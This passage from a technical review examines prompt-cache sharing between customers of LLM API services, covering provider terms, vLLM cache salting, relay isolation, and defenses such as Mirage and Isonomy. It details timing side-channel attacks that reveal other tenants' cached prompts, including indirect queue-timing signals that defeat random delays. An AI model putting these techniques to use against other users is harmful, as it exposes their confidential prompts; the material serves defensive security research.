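The design of the 2024 test is also out of date. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI by default saves state up to the end of a message, so two long messages with the same beginning but different endings produce no hit, even within one account. Anthropic's main interface caches nothing unless the customer requests it. For recent Gemini Flash models, Google sets a caching minimum of 4,096 tokens, and the matching part of Fahey's prompts was only 3,891 tokens long. Repeating either audit unchanged on these models will probably show no sharing, even if the provider does share its cache between customers.

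*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds two checks to each test between accounts to rule out some misleading results. The first account repeats its own text, which must produce a hit, and the second account sends an unrelated text, which must not. If the first check fails, the cache never stored the text or has already dropped it, so the test can't show whether the accounts are isolated. The second check catches a service that reports hits indiscriminately. A test that passes both checks can still miss sharing because of routing, so it needs many repetitions. Even then, a negative result applies only to the model, route and period that the auditor tested.

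### What providers' terms say now

Documentation can cover details that a test cannot reveal, such as how long the provider may keep a cache entry and whether it writes the entry to disk. But documentation is a promise by the provider, so a buyer with sensitive data has reason to check what it says about sharing the cache between customers.

The table draws on current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, DeepSeek's *Context Caching* and *Rate Limit & Isolation*, and *Prompt caching* from DeepInfra, which hosts open models.

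| Provider and date of terms | Who can share entries | Retention | Where the state is kept | What the customer can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 23, 2026 | One organization, within one processing region | GPT-5.6 and later: at least 30 minutes or 12 hours; 24 hours at most | May use encrypted storage local to the GPU | Separate keys for its own users; minimum lifetime; caching off for a request on newer models |
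| Anthropic, November 22, 2026 | One workspace; one organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, then prompt deletion | Memory only | Whether to cache, except in Managed Agents, where caching is always on; minimum lifetime |
| Google Cloud, October 30–31, 2026 | One project | Automatic caching: 24 hours at most; caches the customer creates: 60 minutes by default, no maximum | Memory; also encrypted durable storage for some models | Durable storage off, or all automatic caching off; deletion of caches it created |
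| DeepSeek, June 11 (storage) and November 26, 2026 (separation) | Users with the same user ID within an account | Usually a few hours to a few days after last use | Disk | A user ID for each of its own users |
| DeepInfra, December 3, 2026 | One account, for each model | Until a period of inactivity; optional 5 minutes or 1 hour | Not stated | Cache keys; optional guaranteed retention |

Retention limits how long an attacker has to test a guess. On Anthropic, each request that uses an entry restarts its five-minute lifetime, so a busy chatbot's instructions can stay available all day. DeepSeek may keep a text for days even if nobody sends it again. Google Cloud moves entries to durable storage when memory runs short, on models including Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is on by default, so a customer whose rules forbid storing data on disk has to switch it off.

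DeepSeek's current terms are clearer about separation between the users of one account than about separation between accounts. In 2024 the company said it isolated the cache for each user, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this from the token counts.

Of the seven providers that shared caches across all users in 2024, OpenAI and DeepInfra now promise to keep customers' caches separate, as the table shows, and so do Azure and Fireworks. Microsoft does not share prompt caches between Azure subscriptions. On an undated page, Fireworks promises each account its own cache on its shared service and gives timing attacks as a reason. A dedicated Fireworks deployment, which one customer rents for itself, uses a single cache for all requests by default, so a company that serves many clients from one deployment has to separate them with an isolation key that Fireworks provides.

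Some providers' terms don't make clear whether customers share a cache. Together AI's undated documentation describes the cache of its shared service as "shared across the fleet", which could mean that many machines use it or that many customers do. The service offers no way to turn caching off or choose the retention time. The audit found no caching there in 2024, but the company now advertises the feature, so that result is weak evidence about the current service. Google's Gemini API for developers, a separate product from Google Cloud's, also caches automatically, and Google's page of September 22, 2026 gives neither the cache's scope nor its retention time. Buyers of these services should ask the provider for a written answer or run a test.

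Even clear terms may not protect a customer who buys through a relay. Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts that used OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, but found it at all three when the accounts went through OpenRouter. In the test between OpenRouter accounts, every Groq request that reported a token count showed cache reuse. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key.

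In their August 2026 KeyPooling study, Sun and colleagues ran a wider test and found reuse between OpenRouter accounts for 12 of 28 models, which carried about a third of the token volume they considered. They also connected five open-source relay programs to OpenAI and Anthropic. All five let one customer's request reuse another's state when both went through the same provider credential. A relay's customer therefore has to run the test between two accounts at the relay, or use a provider key nobody else uses.

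## Choosing where to separate customers' caches

An operator can stop one customer from hitting another's cache entries by making the cache key depend on who sent the request as well as on the text. Operators usually do this with a cache salt, which takes almost no compute. Deciding who should share a salt is harder, because people who share one can still test for each other's prompts, and splitting them into smaller groups loses some cache reuse.

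### How a cache salt works

vLLM gives each 16-token block of a prompt its own cache key. Write T₁ for the tokens in the first block, T₂ for those in the second, and H for the hash function. Leaving out extras such as adapters, the keys are

K₁ = H(T₁)
K₂ = H(K₁, T₂)
K₃ = H(K₂, T₃), and so on.

A salt s changes only the first line, to K₁ = H(s, T₁).

Suppose two tenants send the same 1,024-token instructions, which fill 64 blocks, but use different salts. The salt changes the first block's key, and the server computes each later key from the one before it, so all 64 keys differ between the tenants even though the tokens are the same. The server finds nothing cached under the second tenant's keys and runs prefill as it would for any new text. When the first tenant sends the instructions again with the same salt, all 64 blocks hit. The salt doesn't affect the answer because the model never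 receives it.

*Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, posted by contributor dr75 on April 3, 2025 as the project's request for comments (RFC) 16016, compared two designs. The first uses a single salt for the whole request. The second allows a different salt for each message, so that all customers could share a system prompt, one company's staff could share a document, and each employee's question would stay private. dr75 preferred the second design in the long run but proposed starting with the first, because salting by message requires the server to track where each message starts in the assembled prompt.

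dr75 (2025) then wrote the single-salt version as pull request 17045, which the maintainers merged on April 30. One reviewer wondered how much it would add, since vLLM already started its hashes from a random number chosen at each launch. That number is the same for everyone who uses the server, so it doesn't keep customers apart. The older of vLLM's two engines didn't support salts, and the change made it reject salted requests with an error. If it had silently ignored the salt, customers would have believed they had protection that didn't exist.

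Requests without a salt still share cache entries, so installing the feature has no effect until the operator sets a salt. In August 2025, chang-l (2025) proposed the same mechanism for TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine, with a check that rejects an empty salt.

A salt protects a customer only if other customers can't use it. The RFC specifies random 256-bit salts, which are far too long to guess. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) recommends that the operator assign the salts itself. The server computes each salt from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret key, using a keyed hash (HMAC). Customers can't calculate one another's salts without the secret key, and they can't choose a salt to join somebody else's group.

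The salt also has to reach every place where the server looks up cached state. The three connectors to shared stores that Song and colleagues examined don't pass it on, so two tenants could have separate entries in GPU memory but still share entries in the store.

Salting does not separate customers in a semantic cache because, as Addagada points out, a salt does not make two questions less similar. The operator has to give each customer a separate index to search.

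### Whom to put behind the same salt

The natural boundary between caches is the trust domain, a group whose members are allowed to know what the others have sent. A research team working on one project could be a single trust domain, while each patient who uses a clinic's chatbot is a separate one.

| Boundary | Who can share entries | Who can still test for a cached text | Reuse lost |
|---|---|---|---|
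| None | All customers | Any customer | None |
| Organization | Everyone behind one company's account | Colleagues, and members of the public if they use the company's application | Between companies |
| Workspace or project | One team or application | Team members or the application's users | Between teams |
| End user | One person, across conversations | Someone with access to that person's account | Between people who use the same instructions or documents |
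| Session | One conversation | Someone with access to that conversation | Between one person's conversations |

The right choice also depends on where a service's repeated text comes from. Chu and colleagues measured this in three collections of prompts. In one set of multi-turn chats, 31.47% of the cached state could be reused within a single user's traffic and only 9.45% across users, so separating users would lose little reuse. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, none could be reused within a single user's traffic and 63.10% could be reused across users, so separating users would remove all the benefit.

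Separating caches by session is the strictest option and can be wasteful. Verma and Servan-Schreiber give the example of a programmer whose coding agent reads the same file of project instructions in every session. If each session has its own salt, the server processes that file again each time, even though reusing the cache across these sessions would expose the file only to the same programmer.

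Their company, Tinfoil, also tries to keep its own staff from testing what customers have cached. An operator who knows every input to the salt can submit guesses under a customer's identity and time the answers. Tinfoil's software therefore generates a secret on the customer's device and encrypts it for a secure enclave, a protected part of the server that the operator can't inspect. The enclave combines the secret with the customer's identity to form the salt. Customers who don't use Tinfoil's software get a salt based on their API key instead, which separates their cache from other customers' caches but doesn't stop Tinfoil from testing it. The scheme is only useful with such an enclave, because an ordinary provider can already read the prompt.

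### When one account serves many people

A provider's cache boundary doesn't protect people who share one account from each other, whether they are a relay's clients or the users of a public chatbot that a company runs on its own account.

A relay could try to give each client a separate organization or workspace at the provider, but the provider may not allow enough of them. Sun and colleagues note in the KeyPooling study that OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request, and that Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organization. A relay with one Anthropic organization and more than 100 clients must therefore put some clients in the same workspace.

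Adding credentials can increase exposure. By default, none of the five open-source relay programs that Sun and colleagues ran chose a provider credential based on the client's identity. Three chose a new credential for every request, so a single client's prompts eventually reached the caches behind all the credentials. Retries can also undo a separation that the operator has set up. One program retried failed requests with credentials from another priority group, which the operator might have reserved for other clients.

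A relay can instead send the provider an identifier for each client and ask it to separate the cache accordingly. Sun and colleagues derived such identifiers with an HMAC and shortened them to 128 bits. For a million clients, the chance that any two get the same identifier is at most

(10⁶)² / 2¹²⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷.

They tested the method with one relay program connected to OpenAI. When two clients shared an identifier, or one forged the other's, the second client hit the first client's cache entry in all three trials. When the relay replaced any identifier a client sent with one the relay chose, no client hit another's entry, and each could still reuse its own cached text.

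OpenAI documented the field used in the three successful trials as a way to group requests, and did not promise that it would control access. Fahey warns that OpenAI's cache key influences which server handles a request, so two clients with different keys may still reach the same server. The trials therefore provide weaker assurance than a written commitment from the provider would. Under its current terms, DeepSeek separates users by the user ID that the customer supplies, which is closer to what relays need.

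Relays have to preserve the client's identifier along the whole route. In another of the relay programs, one type of connection to the provider gave each client a separate identifier, but another type in the same build passed on a shared one and let clients hit each other's cache entries. When Sun and colleagues connected two relays in a row, the second could overwrite the identifier that the first had set. An operator therefore has to test each model, connection type and fallback route. If the relay can't carry the client's identity along a route, the safe response is to refuse the request. All five programs could do this in a test where each client had exclusive use of a credential. When one client's credential failed, that client got an error, and the relay never switched to the other client's credential.

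### What full separation costs

Sun and Xiao found that reusing a 1,024-token prefix saves about 68 ms on an Nvidia L40S GPU running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. If 50 tenants send that prefix, the GPU time needed to compute it is

with a shared cache: 1 × 68 ms ≈ 0.07 seconds
with separate caches: 50 × 68 ms = 3.4 seconds.

Separate copies also take up memory. At 128 MiB each, 50 copies occupy 6.25 GiB, which leaves less room for other entries and causes more cache misses.

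The fifty-fold difference applies only to the first request from each tenant. Suppose every tenant sends the prefix 100 times while it remains in the cache. Without caching, the GPU would take 340 seconds to process it. With separate caches it would take 3.4 seconds, which keeps 99% of the saving from sharing. In general, if each tenant sends the prefix r times, separation keeps roughly 1 − 1/r of what sharing would save. Companies that use the same instructions all day therefore lose very little, while a public service with many visitors who each ask one question loses nearly all of the saving unless the visitors can share the instructions.

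vLLM's documentation claims that salting "offers protection without compromising performance". That holds for the cost of the salt itself, but it leaves out the lost reuse. In tests by Chu and colleagues, separating users increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the version with 70 billion. The increase is much smaller than in the 50-tenant example because real requests also contain new text, which the server has to process either way.

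The effect on an API bill can be larger. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from 3,000 public chat conversations, adding the long instructions of a coding agent or similar program before each one. At typical cache prices, complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. The conversations averaged fewer than two requests each, which probably explains much of the increase. Separation can also reduce how much a relay can send to Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't count reused input toward its limit on input tokens.

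### Sharing only the beginning

Much of that overhead comes from instructions that are the same for everyone and contain nothing private. A server can share those and add the salt at the first block that might hold a customer's own text. Since each key depends on the one before it, the salt separates that block and everything after it. This is a simpler version of the RFC's per-message salt. In the replay by Sun and colleagues, this approach added only 1.7% to 2.5% overhead compared with sharing everything, and no client could reuse another's private tokens.

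The boundary has to fall between blocks. If the public instructions are 1,030 tokens long and blocks hold 16, the server can share the first 1,024 tokens, but it must treat the last six as private because they are in the same block as the customer's first words. Some providers report reuse only in steps of 128 tokens, so a relay has to align the boundary with those steps. The operator also has to know that the shared part is fixed. Sun and colleagues allow sharing only for templates that the operator has registered as public. Anything a program inserts, such as a user's name, a retrieved document or the output of a tool, counts as private.

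KVGov, Addagada's design, makes the same division and estimates its benefit from one measured prompt of 2,119 tokens. Without a cache, the first token took 149.6 ms, and with the whole prompt cached it took 32.8 ms. If 2,000 tokens are shared and 119 are private, the estimate is 41.2 ms, so the fraction of the benefit that remains is

(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 93%.

With 1,500 shared tokens in a prompt of the same length, it falls to 63%. Addagada calculated these figures and did not run the divided cache on a server. vLLM's salt doesn't support a divided cache either, because it always applies from the first block. KVGov's security tests were also simulations. Over 1,000 trials, the entire drop in successful attacks came from the salt, and none came from KVGov's other parts, such as its method for deciding which customers to audit.

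Addagada argues that sharing the common beginning reveals nothing, because every customer's request hits it. That is true of instructions that everyone uses all the time. But if only a few clinics use a template, an attacker who gets a hit on it learns that one of them has been active recently. Sun and Xiao's observation that shared templates stay readable implies this risk. An operator can reduce it by sharing only templates that are public and in constant use.

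### Letting a detector decide what to share

An operator who can't tell in advance which text is public could let software decide. Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, stores every new block as private, so only the user who created it can reuse it. A detector then examines the text and lets other users reuse the blocks it classifies as harmless. Simple rules look for fixed formats such as phone numbers, a small language model searches for less obvious personal information, and a larger one checks uncertain cases against the whole conversation. The server doesn't wait for these checks, so they don't delay the answer.

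*CachePrune* removes individual sensitive tokens and shares the text between them, even when that text appears at a different position in a later prompt. A customer's name near the beginning therefore no longer prevents reuse of the rest. In the collection of search questions and retrieved passages that *CachePrune* examined, the user's own words made up 8.8% of the prompt. A standard detector marked 2.3% of those words as sensitive, or about 0.2% of the whole prompt.

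Both systems recover a good part of the speed lost to isolation. SafeKV reached up to 2.66 times the throughput of an isolated cache and reduced isolation's added delay by up to 40.58%. CachePrune cut the time to first token by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing, and reused up to 94.57% of tokens. These are best-case figures from different models and workloads, so they can't show which system is faster.

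Their protection depends on whether the detector recognizes what is sensitive. Names and account numbers are relatively easy to find, but a draft merger agreement can be entirely confidential without containing either. SafeKV lets an operator add keywords such as internal project names, which helps only if the operator knows them beforehand. SafeKV also watches how different users reuse each block and makes the block private again when the pattern looks suspicious. A single cache hit can confirm an attacker's guess, however, so the attacker may already have an answer before the block is made private.

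Detectors also mark text that nobody needs to hide. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found personal information in 19% of the prompts in one collection of assistant conversations and in 76.1% of a collection of training instructions. Their examples from the second include a question about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin. A strict detector would needlessly keep such a prompt private and prevent other customers from reusing its cache.

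In CachePrune's evaluation, an attacker who tried to infer sensitive information from the words left in the shared cache recovered 2.2% of it exactly and 6.4% in meaning. That is reassuring for otherwise ordinary text with the names removed, but it is little evidence about documents that are revealing in themselves. For example, CachePrune shares retrieved documents, which the server selects based on the user's private question, so a document can reveal something about what the user asked.

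Sun and Xiao set up a question-answering program with 429 Wikipedia passages and had an ordinary customer try to tell which of four passages another user's question had retrieved first. The customer was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half load, compared with 25% for guessing. The test gave the attacker a substantial advantage by assuming that they knew when the user asked. Even so, public text can be unsafe to share when the choice of text is private, so a salt that covers the retrieved documents is the safer choice for a medical or legal search service.

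CachePrune poses a further risk because it reuses cached state even when the preceding text differs. The result only approximates what the model would have computed, and an attacker may be able to influence it. SafeKV avoids this problem by requiring strict prefix matching.

### Restricting reuse once it happens

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues first released as PrefixWall, records which user created each block, without examining the text. When another user hits the block, the server allows the reuse but flags the block, then cuts later hits short at that point. The idea is that an attacker recovering a prompt piece by piece has to return to the same prefix many times, while most ordinary users don't. On vLLM, this gave up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separating users completely.

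The design is meant to stop attackers from recovering an unknown prompt. It protects much less well against an attacker testing a single guess, because it allows the first hit. Sun and Xiao measured a one-shot advantage of about 0.98 for that hit, which is close to certainty. The flags also leaked information, because the position of a flag left by a victim's request affected how much of a later request could hit. The attacker could detect the difference with an advantage of 0.97. Clearing old flags is also important because, in the published code, flags stayed on blocks after the server had filled those blocks with new content, which prevented unrelated reuse.

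CacheSolidarity is also designed to switch its protection on only when the response times of hits and misses differ enough to distinguish. Pennas and colleagues found the difference largest for long prefixes, large models, slower GPUs and quiet servers. Switching protection off under heavy load saves work, but it is safe only if the attacker's own response time is the only signal. On ordinary vLLM, without CacheSolidarity, Sun and Xiao could still detect hits from the timing of other requests at loads where the test request's own response time revealed almost nothing. When they tested CacheSolidarity separately, they kept the protection on throughout because the published code lacks the switch.

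PrivKV-Sched, which Zuo and colleagues published in 2026, limits cross-tenant reuse with a budget. Its threat model includes customers who repeatedly submit guesses and observe both timing and the order of execution. Sun and Xiao report that Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the hits the system allows may reveal a prefix, but they give no figure for its overhead. A budget like this can slow down an attack that needs thousands of hits, but it offers little protection to a customer whose secret is whether one document is in the cache.

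The number of accounts that have sent a text is poor evidence of how many people have sent it, unless opening an account requires real proof of identity. This weakens another possible defense, which is to share a text only after many customers have sent it, on the assumption that common text is harmless. Sun and Xiao examine a version from file storage services, in which the server chooses the required number at random for each text and keeps it secret. An attacker with enough accounts can send a guessed text from all of them until it becomes shareable. If the attacker also knows when the victim is active, they can then detect the victim's own cache hit.

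Sun and Xiao recommend using a separate salt for each trust domain and letting whoever knows the domain boundaries set them, which may be the application or relay rather than the model provider. They also advise providers that share caches across domains to make sharing an explicit option and state what it can reveal. It helps buyers to know exactly which text other customers can share, and a description such as "non-sensitive content" is too vague to identify that text.

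## Judging claims that cache hits can be hidden

Separate salts stop customers from hitting each other's cache entries, but they give up the savings from shared text. Several research designs try to avoid that loss by keeping one cache for everybody and disguising the hits. After auditing commercial providers, Gu and colleagues suggested holding back the answer to a request that hit the cache until a miss would have finished. In KVGov, Addagada proposes adding a random delay to every answer. Mirage, from November 2026, is designed to detect customers who seem to be guessing and slow down only the answers they could learn from.

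In *Where the Savings Go*, also from November 2026, Sun and Xiao showed that holding back the answer is not enough to hide a hit, because a hit also speeds up other requests. The timing attacks described so far measure only when the guess itself gets its answer. Under Sun and Xiao's stricter standard, a hit is hidden only if everything that customers can observe afterwards has the same probability distribution as after a miss. This includes the timing of every later answer, token counts, bills and error messages.

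### Where the saved time goes

Serving engines work in steps. In each step, the GPU processes a batch of tokens up to a fixed limit. The scheduler then fills the next step from the queue, normally in order of arrival. Sun and Xiao read the code or documentation of ten engines, including vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, and found this design in all of them. The schedulers never idle while work is waiting, so when a cache hit removes part of a prompt from the queue, everything behind it moves up.

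A supermarket checkout works the same way. If one shopper's items need no scanning and the cashier saves a minute, everyone behind them leaves a minute earlier. On an idle vLLM server with one Nvidia L40S GPU, a 1,024-token cache hit made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 ms earlier, so their combined waiting time fell by more than a second.

Delaying the answer to the hit doesn't change the timing of these other requests. An attacker can send a guess and then time unrelated requests of their own instead of the answer to the guess. Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect delay, in which the answer to the guess carries no information. The attacker still detected hits with a one-shot advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

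The indirect signal can be much stronger than the direct one. With a hit of only 16 tokens, the guess's own response time gave an advantage of 0.07, while the timing of other requests gave 0.987. Results come out only at the end of a step, so even a tiny saving can make an answer arrive a whole step (about 160 ms) earlier.

### How reliably an attacker can detect a hit

The attacker in these tests is an ordinary customer who stays within normal rate limits and knows how the engine is configured. Sun and Xiao simulated other customers by replaying a public record of conversations on Microsoft's Azure.

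With the server at up to half its capacity, the indirect signal from a single guess detected cached texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. At half capacity, the direct signal, the guess's own response time, was nearly useless, with an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text. Abu Bakar's finding that traffic masks the direct signal on a vLLM server therefore gives operators only limited reassurance, because the same traffic can leave the indirect signal intact.

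The figure of 0.98 comes from the second and third runs. In the first run, the advantage for 256-token texts was only 0.50 on an otherwise idle server and 0.87 to 0.94 under load. Sun and Xiao traced the problem to their own test requests, fixed the design before collecting new data, and repeated the experiment with every setting frozen. Because they repeated it, they are unlikely to have tuned the method to one set of results. A second public record, mostly of short API calls, also gave 0.98 or more.

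An advantage close to 1 doesn't mean that a positive answer is almost certainly right, because that also depends on how likely the text was to be in the cache in the first place. The attacker correctly reported "cached" in 732 of 733 trials and wrongly in one of 782. One false alarm in 782 trials puts the false-positive rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. Suppose the attacker tests 10,000 candidate texts and one in 100 is cached. The attacker finds nearly all of the 100 cached texts, but may also flag 0.61% of the other 9,900, or about 60. The share of positive answers that are right is then at least

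100 / (100 + 60) ≈ 62%.

If one candidate in 1,000 is cached, there are 10 real hits and up to 61 false alarms, so the guaranteed share of real hits falls to 10 / 71 ≈ 14%. With the false-positive rate that Sun and Xiao observed, the share would be about 89% in the earlier case and 44% in this one.

Over a realistic network connection, with the attacker on another machine and a proxy handling the encryption, the false alarm rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%. At that rate, if one candidate in 100 were cached, only about one positive result in four would be correct. The attack is therefore much more useful for checking one text that the attacker already has good reason to suspect is cached than for searching a long list.

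### What makes detection harder

Heavy load protects the victim mainly by pushing their text out of the cache. At 75% of capacity, the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. In the worst case for the attacker, the server had evicted the text in 26% to 32% of trials before the attacker could test for it. Providers that guarantee a minimum lifetime for cache entries, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do, remove this accidental protection.

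Sun and Xiao also tested setups with two and four instances, which are copies of the model with separate caches. A router sent each request to the instance whose cache held the most of that request's text. The attacker still detected 4,096-token texts with an advantage of 0.90 to 0.98. For 1,024-token texts, the advantage was 0.87 to 0.88 with two instances and 0.60 to 0.71 with four.

With a router that ignores the cache and sends requests to each instance in turn, a single guess for a 1,024-token text gave only 0.45 on two instances and at most 0.11 on four, because the guess often reached an instance that had never processed the text. But honest customers' requests miss the cache for the same reason, so the provider loses savings in the same proportion.

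GPUs that process more tokens per step make short texts harder to detect. On one such GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. Admitting requests at fixed intervals helps somewhat on a busy server. Sun and Xiao's approximation of a 5 ms interval left an advantage of 0.56 to 0.66 for 1,024-token texts. On an idle server, intervals of up to 30 ms did not help.

Sun and Xiao used the attack only to test for known texts, not to recover unknown prompts. They did not try it on commercial services, whose step sizes and routing they don't know. But an operator running vLLM or SGLang on a few GPUs has a setup very close to the one they tested.

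### How much random delay it would take

KVGov adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 ms. Addagada reported that it stopped a timing attack in a simulation where a hit took 5 ms and a miss 50 ms. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to their own measurements, the attacker kept an advantage of 0.986 to 0.989 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more on an idle server, and at least 0.987 at up to half capacity. The noise clearly helped only for a 256-token hit that shifted other requests by 10 ms, where the advantage fell to 0.67.

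The noise fails partly because it is small compared with the time shift it is meant to hide, such as 69 ms for a 1,024-token hit. The attacker can also average the timings of several answers. The average of 16 independent delays varies only a quarter as much as a single delay, so 20 ms of noise shrinks to 5 ms.

On an idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the shift to bring the advantage down to 0.1. Hiding the 0.07 seconds saved by a 1,024-token hit therefore required adding an average of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to every answer. Across all cases tested, the required average ranged from 0.15 to 4.9 seconds. These figures assume an attacker who only averages the answer times. Against a better statistical method, the delays would have to average 38 times the shift, or 2.6 seconds for the 1,024-token hit. An operator who accepts delays of that size would serve customers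 faster by separating their caches and recomputing the text.

### Why a benefit that customers notice is also a signal

These failures have a common cause, which Sun and Xiao state as a theorem. Let ε be the largest one-shot advantage that a defense allows any group of accounts within the rate limits. Suppose k other accounts use some text, and let R be the difference between the best and the worst outcome for a customer, for instance the longest possible wait before a timeout. The customer's average gain from sharing that text is then limited by

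gain ≤ R × k × ε.

We can prove this by replacing the shared text with unrelated text in one account at a time. Each replacement can change what the customer sees by at most ε, because the customer could use their own observations to try to detect it. After k replacements, nobody else has the text, and the customer is in the same position as if the cache had never been shared. Together, the replacements change the customer's view by at most k × ε, and the gain can't exceed what that change is worth.

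If ε is 0, the customer's gain must also be 0. Their answers can't arrive any sooner and their bills can't be any lower than with separate caches, since either difference would reveal the sharing. The GPU still skips the cached work, so the provider can save energy or use the free time for its own jobs, as long as those never delay a customer.

The limit is strict when few other accounts use the text and loosens as more do. Suppose R is one second and ε is 0.01. If one other account uses the text, the customer can gain at most 10 ms on average, about a seventh of what a 1,024-token hit saves. If 50 others use it, the limit is 500 ms, which is more than the hit saves. So the theorem doesn't rule out a useful speedup from text that many accounts share, but it doesn't show how to achieve one. It also assumes that the other accounts' behavior doesn't reveal what they wrote. It leaves open whether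 a provider could pass savings on to customers above the rate limits without others noticing.

### What hiding every hit would cost

Sun and Xiao also describe a way to reach zero leakage on a single instance. The server runs a second copy of the scheduler, but not of the model. This copy receives the same requests and treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss, so its timing matches what customers would see without sharing. The real engine skips the cached work but waits for the copy to finish each step, and it sends out answers, errors and bills at the copy's times.

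The guarantee requires exact timers and computation in which a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch, which vLLM 0.26 doesn't provide. The provider also has to decide how long each of the copy's steps should last without running the skipped work. To be safe, it has to allow for the longest plausible duration in every step that might contain a hit.

Sun and Xiao illustrate how much server time the pauses take, using a server fully occupied with prefill. If the provider's uncertainty is 16% of a step, the pauses use up the 68 ms saved by one 1,024-token hit in 0.068 / 0.16 ≈ 0.4 seconds. If the uncertainty is only 0.13%, that takes about 50 seconds. The pauses keep accumulating after that, so the scheme suits a provider that cares more about energy than capacity.

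Small timing errors can also reopen the leak. In a test that ran only a model's main calculations, steps ran slightly faster after the idle time left by a cache hit. With a safety margin of 2% per step, the advantage was still 0.55. A 5% margin hid the difference in one run, but in a second run the advantage ranged from 0.19 to 0.57 at nominal margins of 3%, 5% and 7%. Sun and Xiao attribute this to the release timer, whose overshoot varied by about 10 millionths of a second.

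### Mirage: slowing down answers after repeated guesses

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that recovering an unknown text takes many guesses. Identifying one of about a million equally likely texts requires 20 bits of information, so an attacker who gains one bit per guess needs at least 20 guesses. The defense therefore counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. By default, the system answers the first continuation at full speed, and a second one soon afterwards triggers the defense. The user's score then decays, taking about 138 seconds without further guesses to fall back to the threshold.

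Once triggered, Mirage delays both hits and misses until they take as long as a slow miss, a time it estimates from recent traffic. It delays every token in the answer by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next ones arrive in a suspicious burst. It also releases simultaneous answers in random order, which blocks attacks such as OptiLeak that rely on their order.

In tests on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage reduced the success rate of the Early Bird attack from 92.4% to 0.2%, InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and OptiLeak from 68.8% to zero. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a legitimate first request took 150 ms, the same as without a defense, and a request during an attack took 418 ms. The GPU never recomputes the shared text, so at high load Mirage served about 1.6 times as many requests as a server with separate caches.

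Yan and Zhang prove that the attacker's remaining advantage on a delayed guess is no larger than the remaining timing difference between hits and misses, which has to be measured. Their main test gave an AUC of 0.53, which they convert to an advantage of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, or about 17 delayed guesses per bit. A stronger test that used the timing of every token gave an AUC of up to 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model, which converts to an advantage of 0.26, or about four guesses per bit. Some of the increase may be noise, since their measure counts a chance deviation in either direction as a leak, but 0.06 should not be treated as an upper limit.

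Mirage protects poorly against someone who wants to confirm one known text, because that takes a single guess and Mirage doesn't delay the first guess by default. Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's delay rules on recorded traffic while evaluating a design of their own. They found that the attacker's first guess had an advantage of 0.24, about the same as with no defense, and that later guesses were indistinguishable from chance. They had to choose some settings that Yan and Zhang don't specify, but Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide everything in the first guess. An operator can set Mirage to delay the first guess too, but then every request for sensitive text takes about 417 ms, even when nobody is attacking.

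Deciding whose guesses to count together is also difficult. When all users shared one count, Mirage flagged ordinary use of a popular document as an attack and slowed 93% of legitimate requests from 25 ms to 87 ms. Counting each user's guesses separately removed these false alarms in a simulation, but it gives an attacker one free guess for every verified account, which is enough to test several candidates.

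The theorem applies fully to Mirage. An honest visitor who gets an answer in 150 ms instead of 417 ms visibly benefits from other people's text, and an attacker can measure the same difference. Mirage also leaves the engine's scheduler unchanged and lets unrelated requests through at full speed, so requests queued behind a cache hit should still benefit from the time it saves. *Where the Savings Go* doesn't test Mirage, but nothing in Mirage's design closes that channel.

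### Isonomy: timing each hit as if it had missed

Sun and Xiao (2026) acknowledge that their design, *Isonomy*, hides a hit only from the request that received it, but argue that this may be enough on a large service. Isonomy is also stricter than current providers about which requests can share a cache. By default, it isolates every request, even from others in the same account, because an AI agent can send requests that nobody has reviewed and a thief can use a stolen key. In their tests, an attacker inside the victim's account learned about as much with isolation by account as with no isolation.

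For each cache hit, Isonomy calculates when the same request would have finished if it had missed. This is difficult because a router tends to send a request to the instance that already holds its text, while a miss might have gone to another instance with a longer or shorter queue. Isonomy therefore determines where the miss would have gone, using only information that doesn't depend on the hit. When Sun and Xiao deliberately based the delay on the wrong instance, an attacker could detect hits with an advantage of about 0.4 just as a second instance came back into service. They argue that Mirage has the same weakness in a cluster, but they tested for this weakness only in the altered version of Isonomy.

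Isonomy can set the release time in two ways. In prediction mode, it estimates how long the skipped steps would have taken and releases the answer at a slightly randomized time. If the estimated spread of miss times is accurate and every hit is ready before the release window opens, an attacker's advantage is at most 0.01 with the paper's setting. In execution mode, the server reserves the place in the queue that the skipped work would have occupied and fills it with other requests or, if none fit, with meaningless tokens. The server releases the answer after processing whatever fills that place, so the timing doesn't depend on a prediction.

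The claim of nearly full throughput holds only for prediction mode. When most repeated text came from the same account, prediction mode kept 98.4% of the throughput of an unprotected shared cache, compared with 94.5% for isolation by account. When accounts shared more of the text, prediction mode kept 97.7% and isolation kept 80.2%. Execution mode kept only 48% and 52% in these two cases, because the server often found no suitable request to fill the gap.

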